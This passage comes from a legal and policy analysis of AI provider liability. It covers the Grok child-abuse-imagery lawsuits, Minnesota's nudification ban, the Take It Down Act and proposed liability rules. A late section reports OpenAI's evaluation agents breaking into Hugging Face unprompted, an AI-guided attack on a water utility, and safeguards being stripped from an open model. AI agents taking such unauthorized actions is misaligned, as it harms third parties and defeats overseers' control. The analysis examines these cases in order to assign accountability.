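The state-law claims include negligence and strict liability for defective design. These claims depend more on the precautions xAI could have taken than on what it knew about any one image. The complaint lists several that it calls industry standard, such as removing sexual material from training data, blocking certain prompts and checking each image before returning it. A provider can run prompt and image checks on its own servers, so these checks would protect people regardless of which app sent the request.

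xAI may not have known who the end user was, but its servers would have processed the photograph, the prompt and the resulting image. That is a good answer to the usual defense that an API provider can't see the end user, because no fact about the user could justify a sexual image of a schoolgirl.

The plaintiffs' lawyers may be too generous to xAI's competitors when they say every other major AI company took the standard precautions. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR story, says that Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users alter images to show people in bikinis. Both companies' chatbots refused the prompt "put her in a bikini" when NPR tested it in July 2026. The refusals show that the precaution is feasible, but not that every other company was taking it when someone made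 the Tennessee images.

### The July amendment

In July 2026 the plaintiffs amended their complaint. They now allege that the app on the man's phone relied on image tools from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and they have added that company as a defendant. Stability AI lets developers download its models, so it usually doesn't see the requests and can't cut off an app that abuses a model.

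The claim against Stability AI therefore concerns how it trained and released its models, rather than how it supervised an API. The plaintiffs allege that it trained early versions on data known to contain CSAM. They also say it restricted sexual content in a later version, found that users disliked this, and dropped the restrictions from the next release. Stability AI told NPR that it had robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong".

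The plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser describe two proposed nationwide classes, one for people whose childhood photographs someone altered through Grok and one for victims of apps built on Stability AI's models. The Tennessee app seems to have moved from the first class to the second, which would make the suit a much weaker test of API liability than it was in March. The app may also have used both companies' models, and then someone would have to work out which model made each image.

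The original theory already had a problem with dates. The complaint describes an image API that xAI announced on January 28, 2026, a month after the arrest. The app could have had earlier access, but the plaintiffs would need to prove it. Even with a police investigation and a search of the man's phone, they named one supplier in March and another in July. A victim who has only the image will find it even harder to identify the right company, unless a provider keeps logs or marks its output.

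The two plaintiffs who joined in July have simpler cases, because the men who abused their photographs allegedly used Grok itself. Jane Doe 4, a woman in her twenties from Wyoming, says her stepfather made about 7,000 sexual images from one photograph of her at about age 11. xAI sent a single tip about her to NCMEC, the clearinghouse for reports of CSAM. According to the complaint, the tip contained the original photograph but none of the abusive images, and omitted the internet address that would have helped police find the stepfather. The complaint also says xAI didn't answer investigators' repeated requests, delaying the investigation for weeks. xAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

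Both companies can ask the judge to dismiss the amended complaint, and xAI's other cases suggest what it will argue. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) reports that xAI called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" in a suit against one of its users. xAI also points out that its terms forbid sexual images of real people. SpaceX told investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" that use its AI. That claim is reasonable for an app's customer records but less convincing for images that the company's own servers generate.

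### Suing the user

The user in that case is Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI sued him in a Texas federal court on July 14. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, a Reuters report (Brittain, 2026), describes xAI's allegations that Harwood uploaded non-sexual photographs of adults and children and tried to make Grok turn them into explicit images. xAI wants damages and a permanent order barring him from Grok.

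xAI also wants Harwood to pay its costs if his alleged victims sue the company. Its terms contain an indemnity clause, which is a promise by the user to cover losses that arise from his use of the service. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* found no sign that any of them had sued. It also objected that Musk had promoted the trend himself by asking Grok to put him in a bikini.

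To show that it enforces its rules, xAI says in the complaint that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The low ratio doesn't prove that the reports were bad, because several reports can concern the same person and investigations take time. But the plaintiffs in the class action allege that NCMEC found by early 2026 that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports, because xAI had left out the information needed to locate suspects. NCMEC has made a similar criticism of many other companies, and notes that the law does not require companies to include this information.

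Nothing public shows whether Harwood could pay a large judgment. Suppose a victim wins $1 million from xAI, and the user responsible has $50,000. The indemnity clause lets xAI recover at most $50,000, and it may spend more than that on lawyers. If a court instead held that only the user was liable, the victim would receive $50,000 and bear the remaining $950,000 herself. When the user can't pay, the loss therefore falls on the company or the victim, depending on who wins her case against xAI. The indemnity clause could even hurt the victim if she also has a claim against the user, because any money xAI collects from him is no longer available to her.

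The suit probably won't deter many people either, since someone who risks prison to make these images is unlikely to worry about an indemnity clause. xAI can close Harwood's account without a court's help, but the order barring him from Grok would have some value because a judge could punish him if he came back under another name.

He might also argue that he never agreed to the terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. That ruling concerned a clause about where users must sue, but xAI's terms also contain the indemnity clause. xAI has also invoked its terms against Ashley St. Clair, who sued it. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI is suing her in Texas for bringing her case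 in New York.

An indemnity is more useful against a developer that buys API access, because a company with revenue or insurance can pay and can also block abusive users. A shadow reseller can disappear, so a provider that relies on indemnities has a financial reason to find out who its customers are.

### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota's law regulates tools that "nudify" images. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original didn't show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) says the law governs whether a tool can have a nudification feature and whether anyone may offer such a tool for others to "access, download, or use". Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation.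 The law passed with 197 votes in favor and one against, and took effect on August 1, 2026. The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI's bid to block Minnesota's ban on nudify apps* calls it the first American law of its kind.

That definition doesn't mention consent, which makes the rule much easier to apply. The definition therefore also covers an adult who wants to alter a picture of herself.

xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting far too much lawful expression. According to TechSpot, it says the ban could cover images of shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear. The argument is less silly than it sounds, because the law borrows its list of intimate parts from the state's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being". xAI also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe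 $50 billion. That assumes that every image counts as a separate violation and that a court imposes the maximum each time.

Minnesota replied that the law regulates conduct and that xAI is not speaking. It describes Grok's image generator as a tool and says users create the content, citing *Dyroff*, which protected a website's neutral features under Section 230. xAI takes nearly the same position in the Harwood case. The victims need the opposite conclusion, and the March complaint calls each image "the model's own creation". If the judge adopts Minnesota's description, xAI could lose its challenge to the law but gain a useful precedent against the people suing it in California.

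Judge Donovan Frank has not had to choose yet. He refused an emergency order on July 31. In his *Order* (2026), he noted that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law and only three days before it took effect. On September 4 he refused to suspend the law while the case continues. To get that injunction, xAI had to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later put right. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI's delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also thought the public interest strongly favored the state, since xAI did not dispute that Minnesota had an interest in curbing these images.

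The judge did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) points out. Lawmakers elsewhere who want to copy the ban therefore can't treat the ruling as approval of it.

*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the law had led xAI to change Grok in the state before the ruling, and that the judge took this into account. A company can block a feature in one state in its own app, because the app can estimate where its users are. This is much harder through an API, because the requests come from the developer's server, which may be in Virginia even if the user is in Minneapolis. The provider would have to turn the feature off for all its API customers or rely on each developer to block people in Minnesota, which a reseller that hides its customers would be unlikely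 to do.

### The Take It Down Act's 48 hours

The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, deals with images after someone has published them. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images, including realistic fakes, without the consent of the person shown. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required "covered platforms" to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from that person, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. A covered platform is, broadly, a public website or app that mainly provides a forum for its users' posts. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

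The Act punishes publishing an image or threatening to publish it, but not making one and keeping it on a phone. (If the image shows a child, other federal laws may apply.) Some politicians have described the Act as broader than this. Berger Montague's complaint quotes Representative Maria Salazar, who said in January that the law makes it illegal to "make, share, OR keep these images up". The Act's removal duty was not yet in force when the South Carolina plaintiff asked X for help. Today a platform that took three days, as X allegedly did, would miss the deadline.

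The two statutes affect different businesses in the API chain:

| | Minnesota's ban | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| User who makes the image | Not the target | Commits a crime by knowingly publishing it |
| App that offers the feature | Covered | Must remove images only if it also provides a forum for users' posts |
| Reseller of model access | Possibly, if it offers the tool to others | Usually has no removal duty |
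| Model provider behind the app | Possibly, if selling API access counts as offering the tool; no court has decided | Usually has no removal duty for its API |
| Social network where the image appears | Not for hosting alone | Must remove it within 48 hours |

xAI appears in several of these rows, because it runs the model, an app and a social network. Most model providers don't run a social network, so the Take It Down Act would ask little of them.

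The Act would have given the Tennessee girls only limited help. The images circulated on Discord, Telegram and the file-sharing service Mega, so the girls would have had to find them on each service before asking for their removal, and someone could easily save a copy during the 48 hours allowed for removal. Minnesota's approach could prevent such images from being made, but it would also block some lawful pictures.

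### State lawsuits and foreign inquiries

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits over Grok's sexual images. They accuse SpaceX of misleading people about Grok's safety and promoting its spicy mode without proper safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Such claims depend partly on what the company told its customers, so the states may not need to establish whether xAI or the user created a given image. The same theory could apply to a model provider that advertises safeguards on its API but doesn't maintain them.

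Two Arkansas families have also sued over images of their daughters. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action alleging that xAI uses abusive outputs to train Grok further. According to Minnesota's brief, SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. California's attorney general has been investigating since January.

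A Labour member of Parliament is suing xAI in London over fake sexualized images of her. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether the developer is responsible for what its users make. Britain, Indonesia and Malaysia were among the countries that opened investigations after the images spread, and some countries temporarily banned the service.

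The European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. KQED reports that European regulators are also looking at whether Grok's images broke local laws. The Act covers X as a very large platform but probably doesn't cover xAI's API, so the Commission could fine X heavily without deciding what duties xAI has when a request comes from another company's app.

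## Proposed duties for model providers, tested against the evidence

The suits against xAI rely mostly on laws that weren't written for model providers. Scholars, advocates and lawmakers have proposed clearer rules, which differ mainly in what a victim must show before the provider has to pay.

Suppose someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital loses $2 million. The hacker owes the hospital that money under any rule, but usually nobody can find him or he can't pay. The table shows who then bears the loss under five proposed rules.

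| Rule | The hacker used a stolen key | The hacker was a user of someone's app | The provider had ignored a specific notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad immunity | Hospital | Hospital, or a careless developer if the immunity covers only providers | Hospital |
| Liability only for intent or inducement | Hospital | Hospital, or any company that encouraged the abuse | Hospital, unless the provider wanted the abuse |
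| Reasonable care | Provider, if a careful company would have stopped the thief; perhaps a careless key owner; otherwise the hospital | Developer, provider or both, if careless; otherwise the hospital | Provider, if acting on the notice would have prevented the harm |
| Safe harbor for set practices | Hospital, if the provider followed the practices | Developer, if it broke its own duties; otherwise usually the hospital | Provider loses its protection, and ordinary law decides |
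| Strict liability | Provider | Provider and developer; the hospital may be able to collect everything from either | Provider, with or without the notice |

The thief has also run up charges on the key owner's account. The provider's contract with the owner would normally decide who pays those.

### Immunity and the intent rule

The law professor Jess Miers favors a new immunity for output that a user and a model create together. The case for it is strongest when a user has deliberately bypassed sensible safeguards, and for small companies that can't afford to defend even the suits they would win.

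But under immunity as broad as Section 230's, the hospital would get nothing even if it had told the provider which account was attacking it and the provider had kept billing that account. The Dutch hosting company told customers about only 2.6% of the abuse reports it received, which shows how little a company may do when most of the people complaining have no power over it.

The closest bill in Congress, the RISE Act, is much narrower. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a duty to disclose how they trained and specified their models. According to the business news site PYMNTS, the shield would apply only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use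 the AI in their work. It would therefore give almost no protection to a provider when a hacker misuses its model.

Even people who want fewer state AI rules would still allow lawsuits. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball would preserve states' authority over common-law claims, such as negligence. So would the draft Great American AI Act, according to *The Great American AI Act* (2026) by the law firm McGuireWoods.

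A rule based on intent would give providers slightly less protection. Its leading advocate, Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote the majority opinion in *Cox v. Sony* but confined the rule to copyright. The best argument for extending it to AI is that a provider could search for abuse without creating evidence against itself, because knowledge alone would not make it liable. This would remove the incentive to avoid checking, which worries critics of *Bouck*. But the rule would also protect a provider that searches, finds the hacker and does nothing. The plaintiffs suing xAI could point to Grok's "spicy" mode as evidence of encouragement, but the hospital would probably have no similar evidence.

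### Reasonable care

The most developed American proposal for a negligence standard is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes its central test as a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of harm.

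A Senate Judiciary Committee summary also lists claims for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties could sue. The law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who operates an AI system for their own use or a third party's. The tutoring company from the first section would be a deployer, and a provider could be both developer and deployer. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, treating AI as a product would prevent companies from relying on Section 230.

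A negligence standard lets courts distinguish the three situations. A court can excuse a provider that a clever thief deceived and still hold it liable for ignoring a good complaint. It can also expect more of OpenAI than of a company with five employees. The disadvantage is that nobody knows exactly what a court will consider reasonable until after the harm, and the provider may have deleted the logs containing the evidence.

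The hospital would also have to prove causation. Suppose it complained on Monday and the break-in happened on Friday. The provider could argue that if it had closed the account, the hacker would have switched to another model by Tuesday. That argument is convincing for phishing emails, which many models can write, but it is weaker if only two or three models could have found the flaw in the hospital's network. Negligence liability would therefore tend to fall on providers whose refusal would have prevented the harm.

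### A safe harbor for set practices

A safe harbor could tell providers in advance what to do. Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, propose one for copyright, modeled on Section 512. Since several companies share responsibility for an AI system's output, Lin and Guan give each its own duties:

- Data suppliers disclose where their data came from.
- Model developers curate their training data, reduce the model's tendency to reproduce it, and watermark outputs.
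- Deployers filter outputs, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers.

A new "AI Division" in the US Copyright Office would certify and audit companies and endorse technical standards that industry helps to write. A company that meets its duties would keep its immunity even if a user infringes.

The scheme would need different duties to cover fraud or hacking. Watermarking would help trace a scam letter, but curating training data for copyright would not prevent one. Assigning complaints to deployers would also cause trouble, because only the provider can act on the hospital's complaint if a hacker buys API access directly or a reseller hides him. Feng's exemption for providers that sell to businesses has the same gap. An adapted safe harbor would have to require every company that can cut off an abuser to accept complaints.

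A safe harbor can also encourage providers to write policies they don't enforce. Cox, for example, had a 13-strike policy but seldom terminated anyone under it. Google's rules for bulk email senders partly avoid this problem by measuring complaint rates as well as technical compliance. An auditor could send a provider test complaints and time the response, instead of just reading its policy.

Finally, a safe harbor has value only to a company that would otherwise be liable. *Cox* therefore weakened access providers' reasons to meet Section 512's conditions. An AI safe harbor would have the same weakness if courts applied an intent rule to everyone outside it. It would work much better alongside a negligence standard, because a provider could then avoid an uncertain lawsuit by taking known steps.

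### Strict liability

At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that he would apply it when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, it would cover both developers and deployers. Such a rule might help a patient injured because a hospital's systems failed, but it would not help a pensioner who sent money to a scammer.

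The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes a related model bill for states. The bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability across the supply chain, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any liable company. If a court found the app's developer 90% responsible and the provider 10%, and the app's developer went bankrupt, the provider would have to pay the hospital all $2 million. Product liability law normally still requires a defect, which limits the provider's exposure.

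The best argument for strict liability is that the provider profits from the service, can insure against losses and knows more about its safeguards than any victim could learn in a lawsuit. The main drawback is that strict liability encourages over-removal. A notice would also add little to the provider's liability, though it would still give the provider a reason to stop further harm.

### Customers' misuse and models' unintended actions

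Ohm was responding mainly to the actions of a provider's own agents, rather than to misuse by customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity abilities. No customer had asked them to. Liu reports testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. On September 29, an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order against further unauthorized access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

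Senators also heard about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed an attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. In this case a person intended the harm, so the questions about stolen keys, customer checks and ignored notices could all arise.

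The case for strict liability is stronger when no one intended what the model did. OpenAI chose the evaluation and ran the agents, and there was no hacker for Hugging Face to sue. A rule based on intent would work badly because, as Ohm told the senators, hacking laws that require proof of intent were written for human perpetrators. The case is weaker when a customer misuses a model, because the provider is trying to control someone who wants to defeat its safeguards.

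Some cases will fall in between. Suppose a shop asks an agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server to get them. The shop gave a lawful instruction but may have supervised the agent carelessly. A new law would need to settle how the shop and the provider share the loss.

### The bills in Congress

According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties used the September 30 hearing to call for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Hawley, who chaired it, had announced a bill the day before. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the main proposals on liability:

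- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the federal hacking law. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes two main provisions. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Both could face civil and criminal penalties.
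- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as one of the most comprehensive proposals so far. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so that provision would not help victims of a customer's deliberate misuse.
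- The CLAIM Act is draft legislation from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause.
- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This could cover misuse if a court considers the misuse foreseeable.
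- The AI LEAD Act, with its reasonable-care test, has been before the Senate since September 2025.

Reports differ on whether the Hawley-Murphy bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Reports also differ on the standard for liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says AI firms would be liable for "reckless design", which normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The other standard, "should have known", is closer to ordinary carelessness and would be much easier to prove. Under either standard, the bill would cover hacking but not scam letters or sexual images.

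Other senators have discussed enforcing a duty of care through a regulator. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty could prevent some misuse without compensating anyone.

Quick action is unlikely. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, though experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. Misuse by customers fits existing negligence law better,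 because it involves a human wrongdoer whose conduct the provider might have foreseen.

### What a 99% accurate detector would do

Any rule that makes providers pay for missed abuse encourages them to look for it, but abusers may be rare. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive, and its detector catches 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

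| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would cut off 101 innocent customers for every abuser. For 90% of bans to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 90,000 innocent accounts.

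Automatic bans are much more accurate when abuse is common. If a reseller's network brought the number of abusive accounts to 100,000 out of the million, the same detector would flag 99,000 abusive accounts and 9,000 innocent ones, so about 92% of the bans would be correct. Anthropic's millions of bans were therefore not necessarily careless if many of the accounts belonged to such networks.

In the original example, a human reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged account would need 1,683 hours, or about 42 working weeks. If the reviewer were 99% accurate and made mistakes independently of the software, the provider would ban 98 abusers and 100 innocent customers. This estimate is optimistic, because people and software tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both can mistake an authorized security test for an attack.

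At $50 an hour, each review costs about $8. A provider that expects to earn less than that from a customer saves money by banning the customer without a review. This incentive is strongest under strict liability, because a careful review would not excuse a provider that wrongly cleared an abuser. Under a negligence standard, the review could help the provider's defense. But none of the five rules, by itself, would make the provider compensate a customer it bans by mistake, so innocent customers would need a separate right to an explanation and a quick appeal.

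Tiered checks make a larger share of flags correct by concentrating on riskier accounts. Suppose 10,000 accounts use the model's advanced hacking abilities, and 80 of the 100 abusers are among them. The detector would flag 79 abusers and 99 innocent customers, so about 44% of the flags would be correct. Reviewing them would take about 30 hours. This check would miss the 20 abusers outside that group, but the provider could apply milder measures to the remaining accounts, such as withholding a suspicious answer or limiting how fast a new account can grow.

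In a lawsuit, a flag that is wrong 99 times out of 100 should not count as knowledge that a customer is a criminal. The provider may still have reason to investigate, especially if a victim's complaint points to the same account.

### Small providers

Handling abuse would burden small providers more than large ones, as customer checks do with banks. Suppose a complaints desk and secure logs cost $500,000 a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 million, but 0.005% for one with $10 billion. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can burden small companies disproportionately, and that downstream developers are too numerous and varied for one set of duties to suit them all.

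One answer is to exempt small companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their most advanced models and to report serious incidents. Politico's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* reports that it would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. These thresholds make sense if only the largest models pose the danger.

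They would work badly for scams and sexual images, which don't require an expensive model. The Dutch hosting company had only a few staff dealing with customers but attracted a great deal of abuse. A blanket exemption would also attract abusers to exempt providers.

It would be better to give small providers fewer and simpler duties unless they sell dangerous capabilities or have a poor record on abuse. Even a tiny company can publish a working complaints address and suspend an account after confirming that it is being used to attack a hospital. It could buy detection software instead of building it. Small providers might also gain the most from a safe harbor with a short list of steps, since they can least afford lawyers to explain what "reasonable care" means.

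### Abusers who switch to open models

Stricter duties could push abusers toward openly released models, which they can run on their own machines, where no provider can stop them. 葉 reports that users can remove these models' safety restrictions, and that the British security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi K3 model to produce dangerous information about terrorism, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The app in the Tennessee case apparently relied on tools from Stability AI, which releases its models openly. If every abuser could switch this easily, duties on API providers would burden honest customers while protecting almost nobody.

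But many criminals still go to the trouble of stealing keys to commercial models when they could download another model for free, presumably because the commercial models are better or more convenient. This evidence can't show how many others have already switched to downloaded models, because people who run a model privately leave no records with a provider.

Large models also need expensive hardware, so many people rent access to open models from a company that runs them. Like OpenAI, that company processes every request and can refuse customers. Lawmakers could give it the same duties, which would leave only people who run the models themselves unaffected.

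For the rest, the value of a delay depends on the harm. If an open model takes six months to match a commercial one at finding software flaws, defenders have that time to find and repair some of those flaws first. A similar delay does nothing to prevent scam letters, because open models can already write them.

Liability rules could favor open models. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not treat the original developer as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered the model. If a court counted removing safeguards as a substantial alteration, the victim might have to sue the anonymous person who removed them. Williams and colleagues expect that original developers will need duties to reduce the risks from later modifications, and that some companies making those modifications may need duties too. A provider that offers customization through an API can limit what customers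 change, but a company that has released its model for download has mostly lost that power.

Some lawmakers might want to ban open models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged them not to, arguing that open models strengthen cyberdefense and transparency. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks they are more likely to weaken both. All of these companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Lawmakers can regulate harmful uses without settling that dispute. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, for example, covers an app whether it runs on a commercial model or an open one.
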